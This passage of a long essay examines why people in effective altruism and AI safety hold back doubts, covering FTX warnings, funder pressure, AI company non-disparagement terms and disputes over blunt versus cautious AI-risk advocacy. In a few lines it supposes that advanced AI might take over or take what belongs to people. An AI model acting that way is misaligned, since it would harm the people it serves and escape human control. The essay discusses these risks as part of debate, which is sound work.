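*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Hearing the arguments from colleagues might make them worry more, but the survey can't show this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and barely changed their estimates.

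Anonymous estimates can still be imprecise. During the tournament, the institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 per cent. After it showed them the true probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. In later work some people chose the lowest probability on the list, so the second median isn't trustworthy either. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, nobody had yet tried the same test on experts or superforecasters.

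Words can be even less clear than numbers. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI. When the interviewer pressed her for a figure, she said about 15 per cent, which is five times the experts' median. Someone who blurts out a rough number at least lets listeners find out how much risk she means by a word like "optimist".

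### Did an open forum notice covid early?

LessWrong is a website for discussing reasoning and AI, and its users overlap with effective altruists. Some users have congratulated the community on taking covid seriously before other people did. If they are right, that would be a point in favour of places where people can voice a half-formed worry before officials confirm it.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum checked the dates and called this story a myth. When the oldest LessWrong post about covid appeared in January 2020, shops in several North American cities had already sold out of face masks. The post was cautious and recommended vitamins. The US Centers for Disease Control issued a travel warning for China on 28 January, and the federal government declared a public health emergency three days later. The critic found no really urgent warning on LessWrong before 28 February, two weeks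 before the president declared a national emergency.

The critic also cited polls taken in the United States and Canada in late January, and asked whether significantly more than 37 per cent of LessWrong users had been very concerned by then, or more than 16 per cent had seen a threat to themselves and their families. A defender of the community considered the polls much stronger evidence than the rest of what the critic cited. But the critic acknowledged that people in the same survey had expressed surprising levels of concern about Ebola and Zika, so some of the alarm may have come from a habit of expressing concern in polls.

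One defender cited a public prediction from 24 January and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from 26 January. Another recalled that California's health department didn't tell people to stay at home until a week after 13 March. A third thought the community's real merit was its readiness to act on a small chance of disaster, and mentioned a user who made a 700 per cent return by betting that covid would be serious.

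The critic's milder conclusion, that LessWrong hadn't clearly been ahead of the public and was behind by a week at most, if at all, is easier to defend than the word "myth". Nobody polled its users in January 2020, and both sides in the dispute picked a few posts from thousands. The man who made money on covid may have been right early even if his forum wasn't, since he could have placed his bet without telling anyone.

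## Why do people keep doubts to themselves, and did it matter at FTX?

Some people who watched FTX closely withdrew all their money a couple of days before it collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried was still assuring customers that their funds were safe, a claim he soon deleted (Hetzner, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried quietly deletes his claim that FTX customer funds are safe*). A small circle of effective altruists had known since 2018 that half the staff of his first company had left after a dispute over how he ran it, but many others in the movement heard about this only after FTX failed.

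### What people knew, and when

Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes, and almost all their first hires belonged to the movement. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* draws on documents and interviews with seven people to describe what went wrong. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at the firm, recalled that it had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had.

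In early April 2018, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried. They had prepared a document that accused him of negligence, misreporting numbers and not telling investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," it said. They offered to buy him out, and he refused the next day. All four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead about Bankman-Fried's honesty in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. Beckstead later ran FTX's philanthropic fund. By the end of 2018 senior members were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He left the board in 2019 and founded FTX in the spring of that year.

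MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) gives a milder account. He remembered hearing about the dispute only afterwards, from people who called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and too eager to double down. Those complaints are mostly about competence, whereas TIME's sources stressed dishonesty, and a reader asked MacAskill to explain the difference. Several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment in it checked a draft of his account and told him it was accurate, though they may not be the people who spoke to TIME.

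New doubts arose once FTX was rich. In November 2021 Jonas V, who later commented on MacAskill's post, estimated a 10 per cent chance per year that customers would lose their money. He was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud. He also warned that FTX was recklessly spending dollars to prop up the price of its own token. He told one person everything he knew, but later found that the person had forgotten most of it. Other people were too busy to talk, or worried about passing on sensitive information. By March 2022 he had halved his estimate, and he lost some of his own savings when FTX failed.

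In spring 2022 a Forum user warned that too much of the movement's money came from cryptocurrency, and that a crash would damage the movement's reputation or end many projects. The user wanted funders to favour projects that could survive losing that money. One reader, who guessed that 40 per cent of the movement's wealth was in cryptocurrency, replied that the movement spent only 2 or 3 per cent of its wealth a year and that other donors could keep the good projects going. After FTX collapsed, another reader admitted having probably scrolled past the warning because it had few votes and seemed "against the mood".

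About a month before the collapse, Stuart Buck asked on the Forum whether some of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams and money laundering, and why the movement showed so little curiosity about it. He then posted a longer comment about FTX's dealings with several companies that had bad records and about the lawyer it had hired, but deleted it out of what he called "a bit of cowardice." Readers who later found the comment disagreed about how harshly the Forum had treated it. One thought it had lost only a vote or two. Another still thought people had been right to vote it down, because most of it would have applied to any cryptocurrency business.

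*The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, an essay published under a pen name before the collapse, criticised organisations funded by Bankman-Fried for giving him favourable publicity. The author entered it in a contest for criticism of the movement. A panellist highlighted it, but it won no prize.

### Could candour have exposed the fraud?

Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019. The people who walked out of Alameda in 2018 could describe Bankman-Fried's character and bookkeeping, but they couldn't have seen FTX take its customers' money. None of those who warned the movement's leaders say they foresaw a crime on that scale.

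Professional investors with much better access missed it too. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* is by a former employee who spent three months at Alameda in early 2018 and thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive. The writer accepted that Alameda's poor early accounting made poor accounting at FTX more likely, but still couldn't understand how such a badly run company had passed an audit and satisfied its investors. A reader suggested this was partly because the auditors hadn't examined FTX's internal controls, which the law didn't require them to do. A leaked balance sheet and a rival exchange, Binance, eventually brought FTX down.

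Some members argued that nobody in the movement could have known, because anyone who did could have made tens of millions of dollars by betting against FTX. That argument is weaker than it seems, because a person betting on a collapse also has to get the date roughly right and find somewhere safe to place the bet. Jonas V thought there was no great way to do it. A warning can still help a charity decide whether to rely on a donor, even if the predicted date is off by two years.

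Some of the early critics also stopped believing their own criticism. Many of those who left in 2018 had predicted that Alameda would fail, and then it and FTX made a fortune. One of them wrote, in a comment that MacAskill published with permission, that they had "conceded epistemic defeat". They still told people freely that Bankman-Fried was miserable to work for, but saying anything harsher in 2022 would have felt to them like refusing to learn from events.

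Critics had claimed that Alameda would lose money and that Bankman-Fried didn't tell investors the truth. FTX's success refuted the first claim, and people gave up on both. But it was much weaker evidence against the second. If a dishonest founder is as likely as an honest one to look successful for three years, then three successful years don't change the odds that the founder is dishonest.

Insiders also reassured one another in a way that resembles an information cascade. MacAskill was reassured that an investor close to the dispute had kept some money in Alameda, and that former employees took grants from FTX's fund or traded on the exchange. One of the people most hostile to Bankman-Fried in 2018 had started trading there because the company seemed to have overcome its early problems. Jonas V lowered his estimate partly because a leading venture capital firm had invested and FTX had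 passed an audit. They could all see what the others did, but few knew how little evidence the others had. A commenter on MacAskill's post added that people who stayed on good terms with FTX also kept access to its money, so their behaviour was weak evidence of what they thought of its founder.

More talk about Alameda's early history probably wouldn't have uncovered the fraud. That would have taken someone with access to FTX's accounts.

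### Could it have reduced the reliance on one donor?

FTX's fund gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes in less than nine months of 2022, including about $33 million to three organisations connected to MacAskill. A charity could have protected itself without suspecting Bankman-Fried of anything, because it only needed a rough estimate of how likely FTX was to fail. If that chance is *r* each year, the chance of failure within three years is 1 − (1 − *r*)³.

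| Chance of failure each year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|
| 10% (Jonas V's estimate in November 2021) | 27% |
| 5% (his estimate in March 2022) | 14% |
| 1.3% (roughly what a public forecasting site gave) | 4% |

A charity director who had heard the first figure, or even the second, would have had good reason to keep some money in reserve or to hire more slowly. Jonas V also knew of people who advised the fund to leave "FTX" out of its name and keep its distance from Bankman-Fried. These precautions had little downside, and they would have helped just as much if hackers had emptied the exchange.

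Alameda's early history might also have made leaders more careful about recommending Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, who was interested in helping to buy Twitter, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" MacAskill had known about the 2018 dispute for years, so his answer can't be blamed on anyone else's silence. But people who heard such endorsements and didn't know about the dispute had no reason to discount them.

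There are two reasons to doubt that more candour would have helped much here. Charities might have taken the money anyway, since a 90 per cent chance of another year's funding is attractive to anyone with useful work to pay for. And the most direct warning of this danger, from a critic of cryptocurrency, had been public on the Forum since the spring, but it could help only if readers acted on it. The people who knew about Alameda could still have helped by saying more.

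### Money, jobs and powerful enemies

One early employee told TIME that they had seen how Bankman-Fried behaved and said nothing. Bankman-Fried had influence in the movement and was close to MacAskill, which discouraged people who hoped to work for the movement's organisations from speaking up. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at Alameda, described the dispute on 12 November 2022 in a comment on the resignation notice by Beckstead and colleagues. He said he hadn't raised it sooner because he was afraid of making powerful enemies.

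Vaughan also believed that most of those who left had signed agreements not to talk, in exchange for severance pay. Two anonymous former employees replied that their agreements did not ban them from criticising the company. Bouscal, one of Vaughan's sources, looked through old messages and concluded that she had probably misremembered. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* says that its writer had no such clause either and, with Bankman-Fried's knowledge, had told applicants not to join Alameda. Fear and changed minds therefore explain more of the silence than contracts do.

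The fear of losing money goes beyond FTX. A commenter on *EA should blurt* argued that because a few funders pay for most of the movement's work, people censor themselves to match what they imagine those funders like. Another thought that funders made this worse by rejecting applications without explanation. An applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected may suspect that somebody disliked her opinions and be more careful next time.

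In 2021 two researchers published a paper criticising the methods used to study existential risk. It was the 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. They reported that some readers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop them publishing because the paper might offend funders. Others thanked them in private and asked not to be named. The researchers didn't know whether funders would really have punished anyone. MacAskill replied that he was keen to fund such criticism and invited applications. His reply suggests that the fear was exaggerated in his case, but a junior researcher can't tell whether the next grant-maker agrees with him.

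A member of the movement who moved to Berkeley in 2022 kept meeting people who were afraid to criticise funders. In an early 2023 post, he argued that they overestimated the danger and should speak up even if the danger was real. He acknowledged that he could easily go back to a software job if everyone in the movement stopped hiring him. One reader replied that they had also thought such fears irrational, until an organisation turned down their application because they didn't share its focus on the long-term future. The rejection was polite, and the reader didn't object to it. An employer may reasonably want staff who believe in its mission, but applicants still learn that publishing their disagreement can lose them a job.

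Even a small risk can silence people, because the critic bears all of it while the whole group shares the benefit. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a critical post will lose her a £60,000 grant. Her expected loss is £3,000. If the post is worth £10,000 to a movement of 1,000 people, her share of the benefit is £10. The movement would gain more than three times her expected loss, but she has a financial reason not to publish.

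After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder of AI safety work. One critic listed many people and organisations that he thought could no longer get its support, and claimed that grantees were expected to infer what not to say. He said he was speculating about motives. A second commenter, who minded political caution less, described a strong habit of checking with others before saying anything in public. A third suspected that Open Philanthropy simply funded few technical projects. Neither outsiders nor applicants can easily tell which explanation is correct, and applicants may keep quiet whichever it is.

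### Looking foolish and protecting the movement

People keep quiet in ordinary workplaces too. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was that others would see them in a bad light. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage for the whole workforce, but the reason fits what effective altruists said about themselves after FTX collapsed.

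One member of the movement recalled that, months before the crash, their girlfriend had found some of Bankman-Fried's public remarks about cryptocurrency morally troubling. The member thought of writing to prominent people in the movement, but wasn't sure what the remarks meant or what to ask for, and did not write. Looking back, the member guessed that many people had reasoned the same way and assumed the remarks must be all right because lots of others had heard them and nobody was complaining. If everyone reasons like that, they all take reassurance from a silence that isn't evidence of anything.

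Robert Wiblin had a different reason for keeping an open mind. Bankman-Fried knew far more than he did about blockchains, the shared public records that cryptocurrencies use. When Wiblin interviewed him, Bankman-Fried described a plan to put tweets and even private messages on a blockchain. Wiblin thought the plan sounded daft but was reluctant to dismiss it, and he still thinks that reluctance is a good habit. He pointed out that a similar service had since attracted some users. Bensinger's advice would have let Wiblin defer as much as he liked, as long as he also told Bankman-Fried the plan sounded daft.

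A critic of cryptocurrency put off publishing a long post about its dangers until after FTX had collapsed, for fear that enthusiasts would downvote it until few people saw it. Several other cryptocurrency companies had already failed by then, so the argument would have been no harder to make a few months earlier, and more useful.

Other people were protecting the movement. A former colleague of some people who joined FTX thought their move was a very bad sign, but felt the movement's norms ruled out saying so publicly. The *New Yorker* later quoted a message from a chat group of the movement's leaders. The person who wrote it had noticed that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles, and called this "a major PR vulnerability" that people working on publicity were presumably already handling. The writer did pass the information on, which is more than many people did. But anyone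 who treats a donor's bad reputation as a publicity problem will tell the publicity staff, and the charities that depend on the donor may never hear of it.

The same concern kept people quiet after the collapse, when lawyers were also advising them. MacAskill drafted a post soon afterwards, but his legal advisers opposed it and kept postponing the date when he could safely speak. He had another draft ready by March 2023, but the law firm investigating the movement's links to FTX objected that it might influence other witnesses and told him the firm might resign if he published. He gave his full account in spring 2024, about 17 months after the collapse. He had wanted to speak much earlier, unlike Karnofsky, who had chosen to wait because he expected to think better later.

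Readers of MacAskill's post disagreed about whether the delay was wise. One, who had worked for a multinational company for 20 years, thought the lawyers were right, since any public soul-searching would make the movement look responsible for Bankman-Fried's crimes. Another replied that outsiders wouldn't believe the movement was innocent without evidence, and that repeated denials would make it look guiltier. He also pointed out that lawyers advise a client about the client's own risks and have little reason to consider whether thousands of other people will understand what happened.

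### Reasons for worrying less about AI

People in the movement also hold back reasons to think the danger from AI is small or distant. In 2023 a forecaster published his view that estimates of a 70 or 80 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably too high. His friends seemed to regard one well-known argument against lower estimates as settled, and he felt some pressure to accept it outright, though he wanted only to give it some weight. He also suspected that the arguments he heard were a biased sample, because one community had spent years looking for reasons to worry about AI and no community had put the same effort into the opposite case.

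One defender of high estimates congratulated him on resisting the pressure, but thought the bias was small because people had argued about AI for so long that both sides had found most of the good arguments, and the thousandth reason to worry matters much less than the tenth. The defender also thought that society puts more pressure on people to dismiss the danger than the movement does to accept it. That may be true, but someone whose friends and employer all belong to the movement will feel its pressure more.

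Another commenter, who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, agreed with many of the forecaster's doubts but, before posting, asked a colleague whether it seemed fine to say so. The commenter had heard higher estimates of the risk from people who knew more about AI, marked them down, and settled on about 5 per cent. They noticed that marking figures down could tempt experts to exaggerate. If listeners divide every figure by four, an expert who thinks the risk is 20 per cent has to say 80 per cent to convince them of it. Listeners who expect exaggeration will then mark the figure down further. A third person saw no sign that experts were doing this, but wondered why so many people settled on 5 per cent rather than 1 in 1,000. He suspected they often meant only that they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

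In 2025 a forum user asked how to discuss reasons for thinking that human-level AI might be further away than the community believed. One reply recommended telling people that it was near, as long as there was a real chance that it was, because the public ignores words such as "probably". Other users objected that the question was about discussion among people working on the problem, who need to get the date right. The person who had replied admitted to having missed that, and so had unintentionally applied a rule for talking to the public to a conversation among colleagues.

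AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so some of the doubts people kept to themselves may well have been wrong. But if only worried researchers talk freely, nobody will check the skeptical arguments, including the sound ones.

### Speaking out from inside an AI company

Employees of AI companies risk more than a grant when they voice doubts. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the *AI 2027* scenario, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the publicity.

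The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them didn't involve illegal acts. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 fills part of this gap. It covers employees responsible for managing the most serious risks at companies that build the most advanced AI. It protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a substantial danger of catastrophe and they report it to the authorities or to a superior with power to act. It protects blurting much less. An engineer who isn't sure whether a safety test is too easy may not yet have reasonable cause to believe there is such a danger, and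 the law doesn't cover her if she takes her doubt to a newspaper.

### Who can afford to speak

People with savings or another career can take risks that a graduate student living on a grant can't. Outsiders have even less to lose, but they seldom know much. At Alameda, the people who knew most either had reasons to keep quiet or struggled to convince others.

Mac Aulay seems to have warned the most people. A senior member told TIME that some leaders distrusted her because of office politics during her time at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bouscal was free to talk because she had refused to sign a severance agreement, partly to keep the right to sue. Bouscal had also clashed with Bankman-Fried more than anyone else at the firm, and she told Forum users that they could reasonably give her opinion less weight because of it. She found news about him so upsetting that she tried to keep it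 out of her feeds, and she saw none of his public interviews.

Seniority offers some protection, since a well-known researcher can usually find another funder. But leaders often have more to lose from a lawsuit, and they know that a careless remark could hurt the people who work for them. MacAskill said he was cautious partly because he risked provoking unfair lawsuits against other people and organisations.

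Anonymity helps people who have no other protection, but it makes them less credible. One of the former employees who answered Vaughan used a throwaway account and included the phrase "wireless mouse", which anyone else who had worked at Alameda in 2018 would recognise. Bouscal confirmed that the account was genuine, but noted that nobody could use the phrase as proof again now that it was public. When a second anonymous user mentioned helping to negotiate the severance terms, she pointed out that this meant they were one of two people.

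## Has careful wording about AI risk helped or done harm?

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused many of their allies of lying. They had talked to AI safety researchers, investors and politicians about stopping the race to build AI as capable as people. They wrote that too many of these people privately thought a stop would be best but didn't expect one, and campaigned for something milder without saying that they preferred a stop. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even though these people said nothing they knew to be false, because the silence predictably led others to believe something untrue.

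The people Leahy and Alfour accused were worried about the Overton window, the range of positions people can state in public without being dismissed as extreme. If an adviser calls for a stop to AI development, officials may stop listening to her smaller proposals too. Leahy and Alfour replied that the people who feel constrained by the window are the ones keeping it in place.

The accusation that careful wording did harm holds in full only if people hid what they believed, their silence misled somebody, and plain speech would probably have done better. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, an official may guess what an adviser is hiding and so not be misled, and an adviser may speak plainly and still lose the vote.

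### Asking for less than you want

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's written plan for adding safeguards, or pausing, as its AI becomes more capable. They believed that many people in AI safety praised these plans loudly but said only in private that a saner world would stop. As a result, the two kept hearing that they were in a minority and that there was an acceptable way to carry on. If they were right about what their allies thought, officials were getting filtered evidence.

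The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying", which most people don't use for silence. It also defended the tactic, arguing that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't misstate their preference elsewhere. Similarly, someone might think that a perfect society would pause, but that scaling policies are the best thing to ask for in this one. Another reader complained that the top comment was about word choice and that what people should say had received less attention.

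The wage example is persuasive partly because everyone expects a wage campaigner to want more than she asks for. An official who meets a supporter of scaling policies has much less reason to suspect that the supporter wants the whole industry to stop. Asking for less than you want can therefore mislead people in a new dispute, even if it is harmless in a familiar one.

habryka and OliviaJ discussed the accusation in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023). Habryka is Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and then moved to Washington, where she became more sympathetic to people who work with government. She had heard secondhand of someone who mentioned existential risk and whose congressional office then took them less seriously. The danger also takes a long time to explain. She was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on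 to terrorists or hostile states misusing AI, which was closer to the policies she was recommending and also true.

She still thought officials were getting the wrong impression, partly because of the tone. They heard that AI had immense potential and immense risks, and that policy should balance innovation and safety. People who talk like that don't sound as if they think everyone might die. But she knew sounding grave could get a person ridiculed.

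Habryka objected to people dodging direct questions, though he didn't blame them for skipping a long explanation. When a senator who had already raised "apocalyptic risks" from AI asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, how likely they were and how soon they might come, Matheny said he didn't know. Habryka took this as evasion, though it may have been an honest answer. He objected even more to people in Washington who asked friends to hide their links to effective altruism. He expected that outsiders who discovered such a network on their own would stop trusting anyone connected with it.

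By then, *Politico* had published articles about the movement's influence in Washington. OliviaJ thought the exposure had hardly hindered anyone's work, which suggested to her that people had overestimated the harm of being open.

Conjecture had felt the same temptations. Habryka recalled that a few months earlier Alfour had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy with the companies harder. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. If Habryka's version is right, it suggests that people who believe in candour give it up when they have a relationship to protect, though it doesn't refute the argument for candour.

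### Plain content and rude tone

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also thought his allies cowardly, but he explained more carefully what he wanted from them. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) asked people to say plainly which problem they really think is most important. They could do this politely, for instance by telling a senator that he needn't agree and that they could meanwhile work together on what they had in common. In a message that Bensinger passed on, Soares complained that readers kept confusing this with advice to be brazen or rude.

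Soares's standard depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose an expert thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will probably kill everyone. By his standard, she is cowardly if she tells an official only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, or if she argues that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention, because she doesn't think the chance is tiny. A colleague who thinks the chance is tiny could make the same argument candidly.

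Soares described a dinner at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a bigger worry, and that this could start within three years, so the guests had avoided raising an idea the official already held. Some people told Soares that politicians at such dinners say what their listeners want to hear. But these guests had not mentioned extinction, so they had given little sign that they wanted to hear about it.

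Soares's other evidence was the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there wasn't time to read it. Soares also reported less encouraging responses. Few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, though most people they could reach through a friend of a friend offered an endorsement. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, some of whom praised the book in private.

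Seven people is a small sample. If only half of all national security professionals would praise the book strongly, there would still be a 23 per cent chance that at least five of a random seven would. These seven weren't a random sample either, since the authors chose whom to ask. The praise shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt book, which surprised even Soares, but it doesn't show that a milder book would have done worse. Bensinger argued that the stark title made the endorsements more valuable, because readers would hardly notice the same people praising a book called *The AI Crucible*. That is plausible, but readers might notice the praise without being persuaded.

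Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed in the comments that people should state their concerns plainly and without embarrassment. But Soares had also recommended treating the danger as an obvious, serious threat, and Shlegeris thought it a mistake to act as if a claim were obvious when the audience disputes it or has never considered it. He said that listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is an ideologue, and feel less free to ask why anyone would believe the claim. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as "AI is a huge deal", and which need more argument, such as the claim that an AI might want to take what belongs to people. He admitted that he had once annoyed a listener this way in a talk, where he had hoped for objections but hadn't made that clear.

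Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find a claim obvious. He was mainly worried about experts who spend their days arguing with colleagues over whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent. When an official asks how bad things look, he said, these experts convey their uncertainty about the figure but forget to mention that either one would be a scandal. Shlegeris doubted that this happened much. Both had talked to officials and had come away with different impressions.

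An organiser for PauseAI, a protest group, offered some evidence against starting with more palatable worries than extinction. For about a year, the organiser had assumed that people who joined over copyright or jobs would later come to worry about extinction. But when a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up, and media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The organiser now always leads with extinction. This is one campaigner's experience, and PauseAI might have failed with any message, but it did give the indirect approach a fair trial.

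It is hard to be blunt without being rude when the belief is about the listener. One commenter on Soares's post argued that people who really fear extinction should call AI developers evil. In the argument that followed, another commenter brought up Adolf Eichmann. An OpenAI alignment researcher who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust wrote that comparisons like this did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Several other commenters also believed that the companies were doing something terrible, but they preferred to condemn the work without calling everyone who does it evil, which was more precise and no less candid.

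### One vetoed bill, two explanations

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which, as Soares describes it, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some of Soares's friends had helped draft the bill, and he had advised them to say openly that AI might cause human extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent that.

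After the veto, one of these friends concluded that his advice had been completely wrong. The bill had been slightly too controversial, and a weaker version might have become law.

Soares thought the bill's supporters had failed to explain what they were afraid of. Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares added that a request for annual reports looks odd, even suspicious, coming from people who think everyone may die.

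He acknowledged that the veto fitted both explanations. The remarks by Cruz and Vance don't help much in choosing between them either, because neither man had a vote in California. A better test would compare two similar bills before the same legislature, only one of which mentions extinction.

Shlegeris and Soares argued about the bill at length, but they disagreed less about its chances than it first seemed. Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares recalled thinking at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve public debate, though he warned that hindsight might have affected his memory. They mainly disagreed about the value of the actual bill. Shlegeris thought it would have reduced the danger somewhat.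 Soares thought its effect on the debate had been neutral at best, because it implied that annual reports could mostly deal with the problem.

In 2025 Soares asked the same friend which endorsements of his book would impress people in Washington. As the endorsements came in, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" their idea of where the Overton window was. But the friend wasn't persuaded about the bill, since a message that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023. Shlegeris credited the change in Washington almost entirely to AI becoming much more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had been surprisingly receptive when he started meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that people who kept making the case bluntly deserved some of the credit. AI was improving the whole time they were doing so, so the change in mood can't show how much they contributed.

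### Allies accuse one another

In spring 2026 someone asked Bensinger why he thought effective altruism was only about 55 per cent likely to have had a good effect on AI risk. He answered with the post on X about society's need for people who blurt. In it he accused effective altruists of tailoring what they said and of dismissing unwelcome views as immodest when it suited them.

He attributed three attitudes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". They ignored dangers that weren't visible in today's systems. They assumed, until someone proved otherwise, that alignment would work and that governments couldn't cooperate. And they played down their fears to save their influence for a better moment, which never seemed to come.

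The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this wasn't true. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50 per cent on his personal blog, and had said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI development. Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished for another five to ten years. Alexander argued that the two men didn't believe every plan except a pause was hopeless, and so didn't say it. In theory he supported MIRI's campaign for a pause, but he feared that any help he gave would go towards "knifing other safety advocates" while less careful companies carried on. He added that MIRI's own early warnings had drawn investors into AI.

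Shlegeris thought both men were confused. He guessed that Bensinger had spent fewer than 40 hours talking to the people at Open Philanthropy whose views he was describing. Shlegeris thought the first two attitudes described Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, but not the staff who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy. He said those staff had never pressed him to play down his own concerns. He conceded that some other effective altruists were evasive, but called much of the post a caricature and advised readers to place very little trust in Bensinger's claims about other people's beliefs.

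He also believed that Amodei sincerely put the risk from misaligned AI below 5 per cent, an opinion he considered indefensible. Alexander accepted this, and thought that Amodei was more worried about something like a permanent dictatorship. That weakens Alexander's best example, because Amodei was frank in giving a 25 per cent chance that things go really badly, but a listener can't tell from that whether he fears that AI will kill people, help someone rule them, or do something else.

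Habryka partly defended Bensinger. He said that Shlegeris had answered on behalf of the wrong people, most of whom no longer worked for the funder. He thought Bensinger's description was something of a caricature but fitted Anthropic's leaders fairly well and, he guessed, the current heads of Open Philanthropy's successor and of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He also thought that some of the funder's former staff, including the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had once held similar views. Shlegeris did not remember this. Both men asked ChatGPT to search Cotra's writings. Shlegeris thought it had found nothing relevant, while Habryka thought the results were compatible with his claim. Habryka was only about 75 per cent confident that the remarks he remembered existed in writing.

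Bensinger then apologised. He had written the post as a quick reply to one person, who could ask what he meant, and then posted it separately because he didn't want to hide it inside a discussion. He hadn't added the context that strangers would need, though it was shown to thousands of people who couldn't ask. He had mixed up the present opinions of a few leaders with habits he thought were widespread, and had sarcastically built his criticisms into his summaries of their beliefs. He hadn't meant to condemn all of Open Philanthropy's staff.

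Bensinger restated his charge in a narrower form that was easier to check, arguing that Anthropic's most visible statements didn't give outsiders an adequate warning. He cited Amodei's advice to lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and that it might be best to approach them through more immediate ones. Bensinger thought "distant" was misleading because Amodei expected extremely powerful AI within a few years. An official who read only that advice could easily have concluded that there was plenty of time.

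Alexander also withdrew his accusation that MIRI was trying to sabotage other people's strategies, after Shlegeris and Yudkowsky told him that hostile remarks by individual staff weren't MIRI policy. The argument corrected claims on both sides, but the participants spent much of their effort disputing who had misdescribed whom.

### Two blunt claims and their corrections

Bensinger's original advice relied on other people answering mistaken objections. Two disputes in 2025 show how well this works when the mistake is about what somebody else thinks.

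When Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out, MacAskill posted a short critical review on X. In a published reply, Bensinger took MacAskill to be only mildly worried about AI and broadly content with how the companies were proceeding. Shlegeris was shocked and asked Bensinger whether he had really misunderstood. As far as Shlegeris knew, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at about 5 per cent, considered that much too high, and thought the companies reckless.

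Bensinger had hardly noticed that MacAskill's review called the risk of takeover "enormously important". He explained that the phrase could have been a polite way of describing a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 500 times smaller than 5 per cent. Shlegeris had asked AI systems to compare the two texts, and they rated Bensinger's summary inaccurate and unfair even without inside knowledge.

Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, and that he should have asked MacAskill which of two positions he held instead of building a long reply on a guess, even a labelled one. He said he would link to a correction at the top of his post. But he still thought that most readers of the review would not realise how much MacAskill agreed with MIRI, and that one sentence about the value of being able to slow AI down would have prevented the confusion. Shlegeris disagreed. He argued that the book's central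 claim was that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that MacAskill was entitled to answer the claim the book emphasised.

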